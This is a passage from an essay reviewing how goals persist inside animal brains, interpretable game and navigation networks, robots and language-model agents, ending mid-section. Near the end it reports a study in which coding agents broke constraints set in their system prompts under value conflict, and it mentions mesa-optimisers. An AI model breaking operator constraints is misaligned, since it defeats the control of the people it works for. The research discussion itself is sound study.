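The amount of training does not reliably predict whether an animal is working for an outcome or acting from habit. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats pressed only when a tone was on, and food was available during only about half the tones. They were still working for the outcome after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other designs can produce a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports rats that ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions,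 responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31.

Devaluation experiments show whether persistence depends on a represented outcome, but not how the brain keeps that representation. The rat's dislike of the pellets has to last from the sickness to the test, but its rate of pressing doesn't show whether a single pattern of brain activity continued throughout.

### Three seconds in the prefrontal cortex

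Neuroscientists have studied shorter intervals more directly. In a common task, a monkey sees a spot flash on a screen, waits a few seconds, and then must look where the spot was. The remembered position is the target of the monkey's next movement, so the memory is close to being a goal. In early recordings, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex kept firing throughout the wait, at rates that depended on the spot's position.

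A single neuron integrates its input over only about 10 to 100 milliseconds, so a memory that lasts for seconds probably needs a network. The leading theory is that neurons excite one another strongly enough to hold the network in an attractor, with a different attractor for each remembered position. If so, the brain would have a stable realiser in the stricter sense.

However, many of these neurons change their firing during the wait. Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2016), in *Stable population coding for working memory coexists with heterogeneous neural dynamics*, analysed recordings from two tasks with three-second delays. One was the spot task (645 neurons). In the other (479 neurons), monkeys felt a vibration on a finger, then another after the delay, and judged which had the higher frequency. In both tasks, activity late in the delay resembled activity early in the delay no more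 than it resembled activity before the cue.

Even so, Murray and colleagues found fixed combinations of the neurons' firing rates that gave a steady reading of what the monkey was remembering. A simplified example with two neurons shows how this is possible:

| Remembered side | Early in the delay (spikes per second) | Late in the delay (spikes per second) | First neuron minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
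| Left | 12 and 8 | 22 and 18 | +4 both times |
| Right | 8 and 12 | 18 and 22 | −4 both times |

Each neuron's firing rate nearly doubles or more than doubles, but the difference between the two rates stays the same. Another brain area that responded to this difference could read the memory at any moment without tracking how much time had passed.

In the real data, two such combinations were enough for position and one was enough for frequency. A decoder that used them identified the stimulus better than chance throughout the delay. It did about as well as a decoder the researchers refitted for each moment, but the refitted decoder did better while the cue was present and early in the delay, so part of the code does change.

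Other studies of the prefrontal cortex also found a mixture of change and stability. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, analysed three versions of the spot task in four monkeys. Activity patterns changed at key stages of the task, but the relationships between the patterns for different positions stayed the same. Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, recorded from four prefrontal regions. The population of neurons reached a stable state during the delay, but its tuning was reversed from when the cue was visible, so a readout fitted to the cue period would tend to give the wrong answer during the delay.

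The change may even be useful. According to *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* (2023), it arises when a network takes in information in the way that best preserves it. Recordings from monkeys confirmed a key prediction of this theory.

The vibration task is weaker evidence about goals because the monkey's goal of reporting the higher frequency was the same on every trial. The remembered frequency was a fact the monkey needed for the comparison.

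### Whether the firing ever stops

Murray and colleagues combined neurons from different trials, so their analysis could have missed brief gaps in activity within a single trial. The neuroscientist Earl Miller and colleagues looked for such gaps in an experiment that MIT News described in 2016. Animals saw three coloured squares, remembered them for about two seconds, and then had to notice which one had changed colour. During this delay, groups of prefrontal neurons were active only in brief bursts.

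If firing stops between bursts, something else has to hold the memory. One proposal, the synaptic theory of working memory, is that firing temporarily changes the strength of the connections between the neurons involved. *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026) explains that these changes fade over about a second, so the brain would have to reactivate the memory to keep it. It also describes an experiment in which a magnetic pulse to the brain brought back the activity pattern of an item that people were remembering but not attending to, and influenced their performance.

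Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, examined single trials from large groups of prefrontal neurons, recorded over 25 sessions with three monkeys. They found "Off states", in which the neurons' firing rates no longer encoded the remembered position. During these states, the position was still available in the neurons' functional connections, the statistical relationships in their activity. They conclude that intermittent firing and synaptic storage work together.

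In *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) found more continuous activity. They recorded 2,297 single neurons from two monkeys over 13 sessions of the spot task. In one example trial, the combined firing of 253 recorded units was above its earlier level in 57 of the 60 time bins in the three-second delay. They also measured the longest gaps in firing among neurons that preferred the same position. The gaps were not longer than in data shuffled across trials, which suggests that these neurons did not fall silent together but fired at different times, covering the delay between them.

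In *Distinct hippocampal-prefrontal neural assemblies coordinate memory encoding, maintenance, and recall*, Domanski, Kucewicz and colleagues (2023) also report that activity passes between groups of prefrontal neurons during a delay, much as a watch passes between guards on successive shifts.

Continuous firing does not guarantee continuous information, because neurons that prefer other positions may fire during the gaps. In further recordings, Mozumder and colleagues found off states in which the prefrontal neurons' preference for particular positions weakened by 78%. Preferences in the parietal cortex weakened by 30% at the same time, so the lapses were partly shared between regions. Off states were also associated with more errors, which is some evidence that the monkeys relied on this activity.

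The two sides of this dispute are now closer than they once were. In the Picower Institute's *To understand working memory, scientists must resolve this debate*, Miller accepts that firing during the delay is crucial and disputes only how persistent it is. The neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang, who defends the attractor theory, holds that it is compatible with changing activity and with intermittent bursts of synchronised firing. Mozumder and colleagues think that firing across the population is enough to maintain the memory, but that changes in connections may help when the firing weakens. How much the connections contribute remains unsettled. If they do carry the memory through a lapse in firing, the memory is held first by firing, then by changed connections, then by firing again, all within three seconds.

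### Drift over days and weeks

Neurons also change over longer periods. In 2017, Driscoll and colleagues followed neurons in the parietal cortex of mice that had learned to run a T-maze almost perfectly. As *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes, the places in the maze where the neurons fired most gradually shifted. Decoders fitted to one day's activity did progressively worse on more distant days. Neuroscientists call this **representational drift**, and they have since found it in several other brain regions.

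These mice retained the ability to run the maze for weeks, but they were not holding a single instruction all that time. In the corridor robot, that ability would be built into fixed weights, but in a mouse, even the neural activity behind a well-practised skill can change while performance stays the same.

One explanation is that much of the drift does not affect the readout. In the two-neuron example, adding the same amount to both rates does not change the difference between them. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) discusses how drift could be limited to changes of this kind, and how redundancy across many neurons could let individual cells change without disrupting the code.

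Other kinds of drift would mislead a fixed readout. Suppose one neuron fires for "left" and another for "right", and over several weeks they swap roles. The two patterns are as distinct as before, but a fixed readout would now send the mouse the wrong way. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) notes that drift within a brain region is consistent with changes of this general type, which preserve the relationships between patterns while individual neurons change.

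The readout may therefore have to adapt. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) shows that adapting is easier if a few neurons change abruptly at a time than if all of them change slightly. Suppose five neurons out of 100 change their preference overnight. The other 95 still indicate the correct side, so the brain could use them to relearn what the five now signal. Micou and O'Leary found that real drift in the parietal and visual cortex does not follow the pattern expected if small random changes accumulate.

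*Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* (2022) points out that gradual changes in an animal's attention, arousal or running can alter its neurons' responses, which may be a simpler explanation for some apparent drift. The amount of drift also depends on what the neurons are encoding. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* (2021) found that the same neuron's responses could be stable for some stimuli but change over time for natural scenes.

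### Neurons that track progress towards a goal

In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) studied thirteen mice that had to reach four goals in order. The mice searched a grid of nine platforms for water, which became available at platforms a, b, c and d in turn, and then at a again. Each new task used different platforms but kept the four-step loop. With experience, mice that found d for the first time in a new task were more likely than chance to go straight back to a. They had never made that journey in that task, so they must have learned the loop itself.

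The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven mice and found that 74% of the neurons were tuned to progress between one reward and the next. For example, a neuron might fire during the last third of every journey, wherever the journey ended. It would then fire for the last three seconds of a nine-second journey and the last five seconds of a 15-second one.

Rajcic and Søgaard cite this study as evidence that animals can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. In their reading, the mice represent only their progress through a general task structure, which can lead to several outcomes. This fairly describes neurons that track only progress, since a neuron that fires before every reward does not indicate where the mouse is going.

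El-Gaby and colleagues also report that many of the neurons that tracked progress preferred one stage of the loop, and that this preference changed from task to task. To explain these changes, they propose that each neuron is tied to an "anchor", a particular place combined with a particular degree of progress, such as reaching a reward at platform 1. The neuron fires at a fixed point in the loop after the mouse passes its anchor.

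A neuron that fires one and a half stages after its anchor also indicates that the mouse is due back at the anchor in two and a half stages, because the loop has four. As the mouse moves on, activity passes to the next neuron in a ring. When the activity has travelled all the way around the ring, it biases the mouse towards returning to the anchor. With a ring for every step, the activity at any moment would contain the mouse's whole upcoming route, including all four reward locations. El-Gaby and colleagues say that other brain areas could use the entire plan at once.

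They tested this in two main ways. First, they identified each neuron's anchor from some tasks and used it to predict the neuron's firing in another. The prediction was correct for 39% of neurons that preferred a stage, compared with 25% expected by chance. Second, they found that when a neuron fired more strongly at its usual point in the loop, the mouse was more likely to return to that neuron's anchor, which could be tens of seconds later. This held even after they controlled for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials. Firing at other points in the loop did not predict a return.

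Rajcic and Søgaard's reading therefore leaves out the study's findings on particular destinations. But the evidence for those findings is weaker than the evidence for progress tuning, because 39% is only modestly above chance and the recordings show correlations. The rings also encode every step of the route, including places with no reward, so they may represent where to go without representing what the mouse wants there. Outcome devaluation could help settle this. If mice that had drunk their fill still ran the same route, the rings would be guiding them to places whether or not they wanted the water.

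If El-Gaby and colleagues are right, no single neuron's firing lasts as long as the plan to return to platform 1. The same activity also represents how far away the return is, and a state that combines a goal with progress towards it has to change as the animal advances. The organisation of the ring does last. Neurons that were close together in the same ring tended to be active together even during sleep.

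### One role, many realisers

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures of goals on the grounds that different internal states can realise the same goal. This multiple realisability can also occur within a single animal, whose brain states may change over time while its goal stays the same. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) draw a related distinction between a goal's form and its meaning, and ask when different goal representations capture the same behaviour.

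The philosopher James Woodward argues that a goal can explain behaviour even though a particular firing pattern realises it on each occasion. On his account, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Suppose that any of three firing patterns could realise a monkey's intention to look left. Replacing one of these patterns with another would not change where the monkey looked, but replacing the intention with one to look right would. The intention therefore explains the direction of the monkey's gaze better than the exact pattern does.

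This undermines the premise that a constant goal needs a constant inner cause, at least if the cause has to be one pattern of firing. A defender of the premise can still point to something that lasts, but it differs from case to case. In Murray and colleagues' recordings, it is a combination of firing rates, which one could reasonably call a stable realiser. In the proposed rings, it is the order in which neurons pass on the activity. When the neural code drifts, it may be only the match between a changing population of neurons and a readout that changes with it.

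Even the looser requirement would not be met if both the firing and the connections lost the spot's position halfway through the delay, and the monkey could then only guess. But researchers have to be able to identify a state's role without relying on the behaviour they want to explain. Otherwise, anything that happened in the brain before a look to the left would count as realising the intention to look left.

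The best evidence would come from changing the states directly. Replacing a pattern with another that has the same role should not change the animal's choice, but replacing it with one that has a different role should. El-Gaby and colleagues suggest an experiment of the second kind, using light to control the neurons in a chosen ring. If their account is correct, this should bias the mouse towards a particular place tens of seconds after the light goes off.

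## What has been found inside trained game-playing and navigation networks

Researchers can rarely replace one pattern of activity in a living brain with another. In an artificial network they can read every internal value, change any of them and rerun the same situation. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the corridor robot's network stores the instruction to turn left. Three kinds of test are available:

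- **Probing** tests whether the information is present. The engineer trains a small classifier to tell left-bound from right-bound runs by the network's activity halfway down the corridor.
- **Intervening on activations** tests whether the network uses the information. The engineer overwrites the "left" pattern with the "right" pattern and watches which way the robot turns.
- **Resetting or removing a state** tests whether the network needs it. The engineer wipes the internal state halfway, and if the robot then guesses at the junction, it needed something that was there.

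Each test needs a comparison. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself from information about the robot's surroundings, so researchers also train one on the raw observations. An intervention might change behaviour just by disrupting the network, so they also try random changes of the same size. A reset puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, which can make the lost information look more important than it was, so the fairest comparison for resets is with a network that was trained on the task without memory.

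*Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from sites where changing the activity changes the output. An intervention that leaves the output unchanged is only weak evidence that the network ignores the information, since another copy may remain elsewhere in the network. For instance, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing activity in one layer at a time never changed a language model's move in 456 grid-world runs. The paper calls for further work to find an intervention that does.

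### Plans in Sokoban

The most detailed findings come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An investigation of model-free planning*, trained a recurrent network to play it. The network's layers could run several times before each move and carry their activity over to the next move, but it had no planning module or explicit world model.

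A recurrent neural network trained to play Sokoban solved more levels if it had to wait before its first move, which suggested that it was planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that this benefit appeared within 70 million training steps in a retrained version. But a network could gain from extra computing time without forming a plan.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network trained to push boxes onto targets. The network played on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and solved 97.3% of new levels. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 values that one layer held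 for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the square's contents. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

The network did not seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Probes for future moves, such as the move three steps ahead, did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they received a whole layer's activity. A plan made of arrows on squares suits an agent that may be delayed, because each arrow still applies if the agent arrives late. An instruction such as "go left in six moves" would be wrong after one lost move.

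To test whether the network used the arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the network took the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route:

| Route they tried to change | Success with the probes' patterns | Success with random patterns |
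|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The plan affects the moves, but the researchers reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, so the result doesn't show how long a single edit would have lasted.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler way to read the plan in a similar network. The network's activity consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the board. In many channels, a high value on a square means the player or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. Taufeeque and colleagues call these "path channels" and count 59, including some that combine several directions.

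Editing the channels for the player's and boxes' movements produced the intended change of move in 88% of cases. Editing only the channels for the player's movements worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on earlier researchers' probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well and still be a poor guide to which activity to change.

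They also tested whether the network needed to carry the plan forward. They set the carried-over values of chosen channels to zero, so those channels had to start again from the latest observation. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while resetting the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

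Eight of the 37 other channels mainly show where the targets are, with some showing boxes or the player. The small loss from wiping them would be expected if the network can find the targets on the board again at every step. But it doesn't prove this, because the path channels held routes that end at targets, and those routes also indicate where the targets are.

### How the network builds and keeps a plan

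Taufeeque and colleagues traced the plan to the network's fixed weights. Some weights start short stretches of route at the boxes and targets. Others extend each stretch one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If a box has two good routes, they suppress each other until only the slightly stronger one remains.

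Part of the plan moves between channels during the game. Suppose two boxes must cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A short-term channel holds "right" while a long-term channel holds "down". Once the first box has passed, "down" moves to a short-term channel. The intention to push the second box down persists, but the channel that holds it changes, so the intention is stable in the looser sense.

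The plan counts as a representation because it guides the network's moves. The goal of getting boxes onto targets is harder to locate, because the targets' positions come from the board and the tendency to start routes at the targets is in the weights.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser in Hubinger's sense, with an internal search and an objective of its own. They note that the values in the path channels work somewhat like scores for routes. But these values do not reflect a route's length, even though training penalised every extra step. The network prefers short routes because they join up sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. At least for the preference for short routes, there is therefore stronger evidence of an internal search than of an explicitly represented objective.

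Not every Sokoban network needs to store its plan, either. Bush and colleagues also trained a 24-block network with no recurrent connections, so it carries nothing from one move to the next. Using probes, they found plans in this network too. The plans became more accurate over the earlier blocks, and editing the first block's activity redirected the network. They call this evidence preliminary. If it holds up, the network rebuilds its plan from the board before every move, and an observer could mistake a series of similar new plans for one lasting plan.

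### A maze network that follows the cheese

A network without memory can also have an internal signal for the object it is heading towards. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that receives a picture of a maze and chooses a move. The network is feedforward, meaning that activity passes only from input to output. During training, the cheese it had to reach was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

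The network's choice depended partly on the maze's layout. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose. A prediction based on three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two paths separated, was right in 82.4%. The network was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the path to it.

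About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with their activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different location in the other maze, the network's preferred move at the choice point changed in 40% of cases. When the location was the same, the preferred move changed in only 11%, so the channels affected the network mostly through the cheese's location.

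The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 values at that stage to a high number. The network then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location.

Because the network is feedforward, it recomputes the cheese signal from the picture before every move. An edit to its activity on one move does not carry over to the next, so researchers have to repeat the edit to keep redirecting the network. Removing the cheese from the picture would also remove the signal immediately. The network would still tend to head for the corner, because training built that tendency into its weights.

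Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representing a goal, but the network does not always go to the location they indicate, whether that is the cheese's real location or an edited one. The channels indicate where the cheese is, and later parts of the network determine whether the network goes there. The channels alone therefore show a possible destination but do not reliably predict where the network will go.

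### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Sokoban and maze networks receive the whole board as input. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) instead studied simulated agents that had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house without sight, hearing or touch. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, which the simulator calculated from its movements.

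The agents succeeded in 95.1% of attempts, mostly by following walls. Their routes scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% would mean always succeeding by the shortest path. They had no collision sensor, but a probe of their memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision.

The researchers tested how far back the agents' memory needed to go by rebuilding it at each step from a limited number of recent observations. With only the current observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels roughly 89 metres. The older information was useful in itself. These agents had trained with unlimited memory and may have been hurt by an unfamiliar limit, but agents trained with a 256-step limit also did worse than the unlimited ones.

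After one agent had crossed a house, Wijmans and colleagues gave its final memory to a second agent, which they had trained to start with such a memory, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent's routes scored 85.0%, and it skipped many of the first agent's detours. The fairest comparison is with second agents given either a blank memory or the memory of an untrained network led along the same path, and both scored 13 points lower. The first agent's memory was just as useful for the journey back, which a record of the moves alone would not easily explain.

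A separate network could also reconstruct a floor plan from the agents' memory, including places they had not visited. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network's memory. The agents' memory of their own past positions was worse for positions on loops and detours than for those on the rest of the route.

These agents built a world model and kept it for hundreds of steps, and the transplants show that it could guide behaviour. They did not need to remember the goal, because every observation included its coordinates. Even the map depended on the training conditions. An agent trained in a single house, with coordinates that never changed, learned the shortest paths there but never succeeded in a new house. Its knowledge of the layout was in its weights. Wijmans and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth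 camera, which may have had easier ways to navigate.

### Holding one subgoal for many steps

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, came closer to finding a stored goal. They trained sequence models, networks that predict the next item in a series, on recordings of agents visiting coloured locations in a set order. The recordings included what the agents saw and did, but not where they were going. In one environment the agent moved on a grid, and in the other it controlled a simulated four-legged robot.

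Knowing an agent's destination helps predict its next move. A probe could read the agent's current subgoal from the grid model's activity, and the probe's confidence rose as the model saw more of the agent's moves. The model was a transformer, which can use the entire sequence so far, so it could infer the subgoal again at each step.

The researchers next trained a small controller for each subgoal. When switched on, a controller alters the model's activity partway through the network and steers the model towards that subgoal. By switching controllers on in the right order, they got the models to complete subgoals in new orders and in longer sequences than any in training. Controllers worked best in the middle of the network and had less effect in the last layers, although the probe could read the subgoal well all the way to the final layer.

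At this stage the researchers chose when to switch. They then added a second network, the metacontroller, to make that choice. It keeps a code, z, that determines which controller is active, and updates it with the rule

z(t) = β·(new code) + (1 − β)·z(t − 1)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that the metacontroller sets at each step. The metacontroller keeps the old code when β is 0 and replaces it with a new one when β is 1. A value in between mixes the two codes, which would blur the subgoal. With β fixed at 0.1, for example, only 35% of the original code would remain after ten steps. After training, β stayed close to 0 for long stretches and jumped to nearly 1 when the subgoal changed, although nobody had labelled the subgoals or required the metacontroller to switch rarely.

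During this training, the metacontroller had access to how each recording ended. Kobayashi and colleagues later replaced the part that used this information with one that used only the past, and trained it by trial and error on new tasks. It learned to solve them. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the original model completed a task by chance only about once in a million attempts.

The code z is a stable realiser even in the stricter sense, since it determines where the agent goes and keeps the same value until the subgoal changes. But the researchers added the component that holds z, and they designed its update rule to let a code persist. The original model did not have to hold any such code.

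Holding the code also seems to have mattered mainly for learning. A version that had to choose a new code at every step began with a comparatively high success rate but did not improve. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that having fewer decisions makes it easier to work out which ones led to the reward. This gives designers a reason to build in lasting subgoals even for tasks an agent could carry out without them.

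### Hiding the target and wiping the memory

Several robotics studies from 2026 remove information that the earlier networks could see. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) tests a robot with a version of the shell game. A person covers a red block with one of three identical cups. The robot is always instructed to pick up the cup covering the block, but the instruction doesn't specify which cup that is. The robot chose correctly in 6 of 20 trials without any history, about as often as it would by guessing, and in all 20 with its full history.

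In other tasks, the agent cannot observe its own progress. To swap two identical blocks using one empty pad, a robot must make three moves and then press a button, but the finished arrangement looks the same as the starting one. *MemBodied* (2026) reports that a robot without memory completed all three moves in only 8 of 50 runs and pressed the button too early in 41. A robot with memory completed the moves in 31 runs and pressed too early in 19. The robot without memory usually made at least one correct move, so its main difficulty was detecting when to stop.

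Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated memory for the target from memory for progress in *MemJev* by changing a trained system's memory during its tasks. The system chooses a robot's next step using the instruction, the last eight camera frames and a recurrent memory of everything earlier. The tasks include "counting" tasks, where the robot has to repeat an action a set number of times, and "reference" tasks, where it has to identify something from earlier, such as the third place where a demonstrator put a cube.

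| Condition | All 16 tasks | Counting tasks | Reference tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal memory | 57.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Memory rebuilt from the last eight frames at each decision | 26.8% | 16.0% | 26.0% |
| Memory not updated once the robot starts acting | 39.5% | 13.0% | 57.0% |
| Memory swapped with that of another run of the same task | 36.6% | 42.0% | 28.0% |
| System trained without recurrent memory | 38.2% | 41.5% | 38.0% |

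When the memory stopped updating after the demonstration, the robot lost count but could usually still identify the right object. When the researchers swapped in the memory from another run at the same stage, it contained roughly correct information about progress but often the wrong target.

The last row shows why a reset should be compared with a system that never had the memory. Wiping the older memory lowered the overall score by 30.5 percentage points, but a system that never had it scored only 19.1 points below the full one. Some of the drop after the reset therefore probably came from putting the system in an unfamiliar condition.

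Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, ran a stricter test of whether a robot uses its memory correctly. In one task, a simulated robot takes a block from one of two trays and later has to put it back. The researchers created pairs of histories in which the block came from different trays but the robot's current sensory input was identical, then compared how the robot acted with each memory.

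The two memories led to different actions in all 64 pairs, but the robot chose the right tray with both memories in every repeat of the test in only 20 of them. The same system had succeeded in 20 out of 20 ordinary runs of the task. In a block-swapping task, the two memories again always produced different movements, but the robot headed for the same tray with either one. To show that a memory represents the target, an intervention therefore has to change behaviour to match the memory's content, not just change it in some way.

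Zhang and colleagues also cleared the robot's memory partway through the block-swapping task and let it continue for a while. Restoring one small, 4,096-byte part of the memory recovered 38.9 percentage points of the lost success rate. They deliberately chose difficult test pairs, which don't show how often a robot would face such a choice in normal use.

### Stored plans, stored goals and recomputed goals

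Persistence came from a different combination of sources in each network:

| Network | What it carries between steps | What specifies the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Sokoban network | A plan | Visible targets and fixed weights |
| Sokoban network without recurrence | Nothing | Visible targets and fixed weights |
| Maze network | Nothing | Visible cheese, or a pull to the corner in fixed weights |
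| Blind navigation agents | A map | Coordinates supplied at every step |
| Sequence model with a metacontroller | A code for the current subgoal | The code, until the metacontroller changes it |
| Park and colleagues' robot system | Progress and what it saw earlier | An instruction supplied at every step, sometimes completed from memory |

An agent with a stored plan can pursue a goal without storing the goal itself, as long as the plan keeps working. Suppose the targets in Sokoban disappeared after the recurrent network had planned its routes. It might still push every box to the right place by following those routes. If a new wall then blocked a route, the network could find another way to the same target only if it had also stored the target's location. Bush and colleagues give examples of the network changing its plan when walls appear or disappear, but the targets were still in view,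 so this doesn't require a stored goal.

An agent can recompute its goal only while something keeps supplying it. The cup and tray tasks take that source away, so the robot has to remember which object it is after. However, researchers have traced a mechanism in most detail in Sokoban, where the targets stay in view. The experiments with hidden targets show that robots need memory, and some also show that changing this memory redirects them, but they do not yet explain in similar detail how a network represents a target that is out of sight.

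## How language-model agents keep a goal over long tasks

Unlike a robot that has to remember which cup hides a block, a language-model agent can usually look up its goal, because its instructions are text that can stay in the model's input. The agent consists of a language model and surrounding software. The software sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model writes, such as opening an email or running a program, and adds the results to the text.

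Language-model agents now handle long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks that long.

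By November 2026, METR had added tasks that would take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Models were still weaker at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

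A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent runs. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to running time. Its experiments let agents work alone on one task for up to six or ten hours. On two of the three sets of tasks, runs produce several hundred thousand tokens (words or parts of words) on average, which is more than many models can read at once.

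### Where the goal is during a run

Suppose that someone tells an email agent to suggest which messages to delete and to wait for approval. The run then goes roughly like this:

1. The software puts the instruction at the start of the text and sends the text to the model.
2. Each layer of the network computes a "key" and a "value" for every token, both of which are lists of numbers. The software saves them in the key-value cache.
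3. To produce the next token, the network computes a "query" and compares it with the saved keys. It then blends the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query better.
4. The model writes an action, such as listing the inbox. The software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The network computes keys and values for the new tokens and reuses the old ones.
5. The model may also write notes or a plan, either in the text or in a separate file.
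6. When the text approaches the limit of what the model can read, its context window, the software prompts the model to summarise the work so far. It then discards the old text and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

The blending in step 3 follows the rule

output = Σ wᵢ·vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in each key. The weights wᵢ add up to 1.

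A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the instruction's keys and values stay the same however much text follows. Their influence can still shrink. If one token of the instruction matches the query with a score of 5 and every other token scores 0, the instruction's token gets 13% of the attention weight when there are 1,000 other tokens and 0.15% when there are 100,000. This is a reason to suspect that long texts weaken a goal, but a real network makes many such comparisons in parallel and can learn to give instructions higher scores, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

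The remaining place to store a goal is the network's weights. They cannot hold a request that changes from run to run, but training has given the model a general tendency to follow instructions, along with preferences about what to do. These can conflict. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes coding agents as influenced by explicit instructions, learned preferences and signals from the code they are working on. The researchers put a constraint in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the text, and found that agents broke some constraints much more readily than others. They name the model's own values, pressure from the surroundings and accumulated text as three likely factors.

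### Whether the cache counts as inside

The cached keys and values look like the lasting inner state that some people argue an agent needs. They are internal, they guide behaviour, and the entries for the instruction stay identical from the first step to the last, so they are stable even in the stricter sense.

The agent does not need its cached internal representations to last. The cache saves computing time, but if an engineer wiped it halfway through the run, the software could rebuild it from the text, and the agent would continue as before after a short delay. If the engineer also deleted the instruction from the text, the agent would have no record of what the user had asked for, unless it had written the request down elsewhere.

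Whether the goal is stored inside the agent therefore depends partly on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is only the network, the instruction text comes from outside at every step, like the display in the corridor, and the network is a goal-conditioned policy. If the agent also includes the software that calls the network, the text is part of its internal state. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) defines an agent as an application that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the requested actions, and it treats the text the application holds as the agent's state. Goldstein and Lederman's proposal to treat each conversation as a separate agent also puts the text inside the agent.

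As with Otto's notebook, neither choice changes what would make the agent fail. Either way, the network must still be able to read the instruction when it acts. Text in a log file has no effect if the software never sends it to the model. The text can also remain after its cache entries are gone, because some engineers save memory by keeping entries only for selected tokens. If the instruction's entries were dropped and the software did not recompute them, the instruction would still be in the file but would no longer affect the agent.

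### An agent that can see the whole grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues looked for signs of a goal inside a network that receives the goal as text. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids with walls to a goal square. Each grid was part of the text input, with one token per square.

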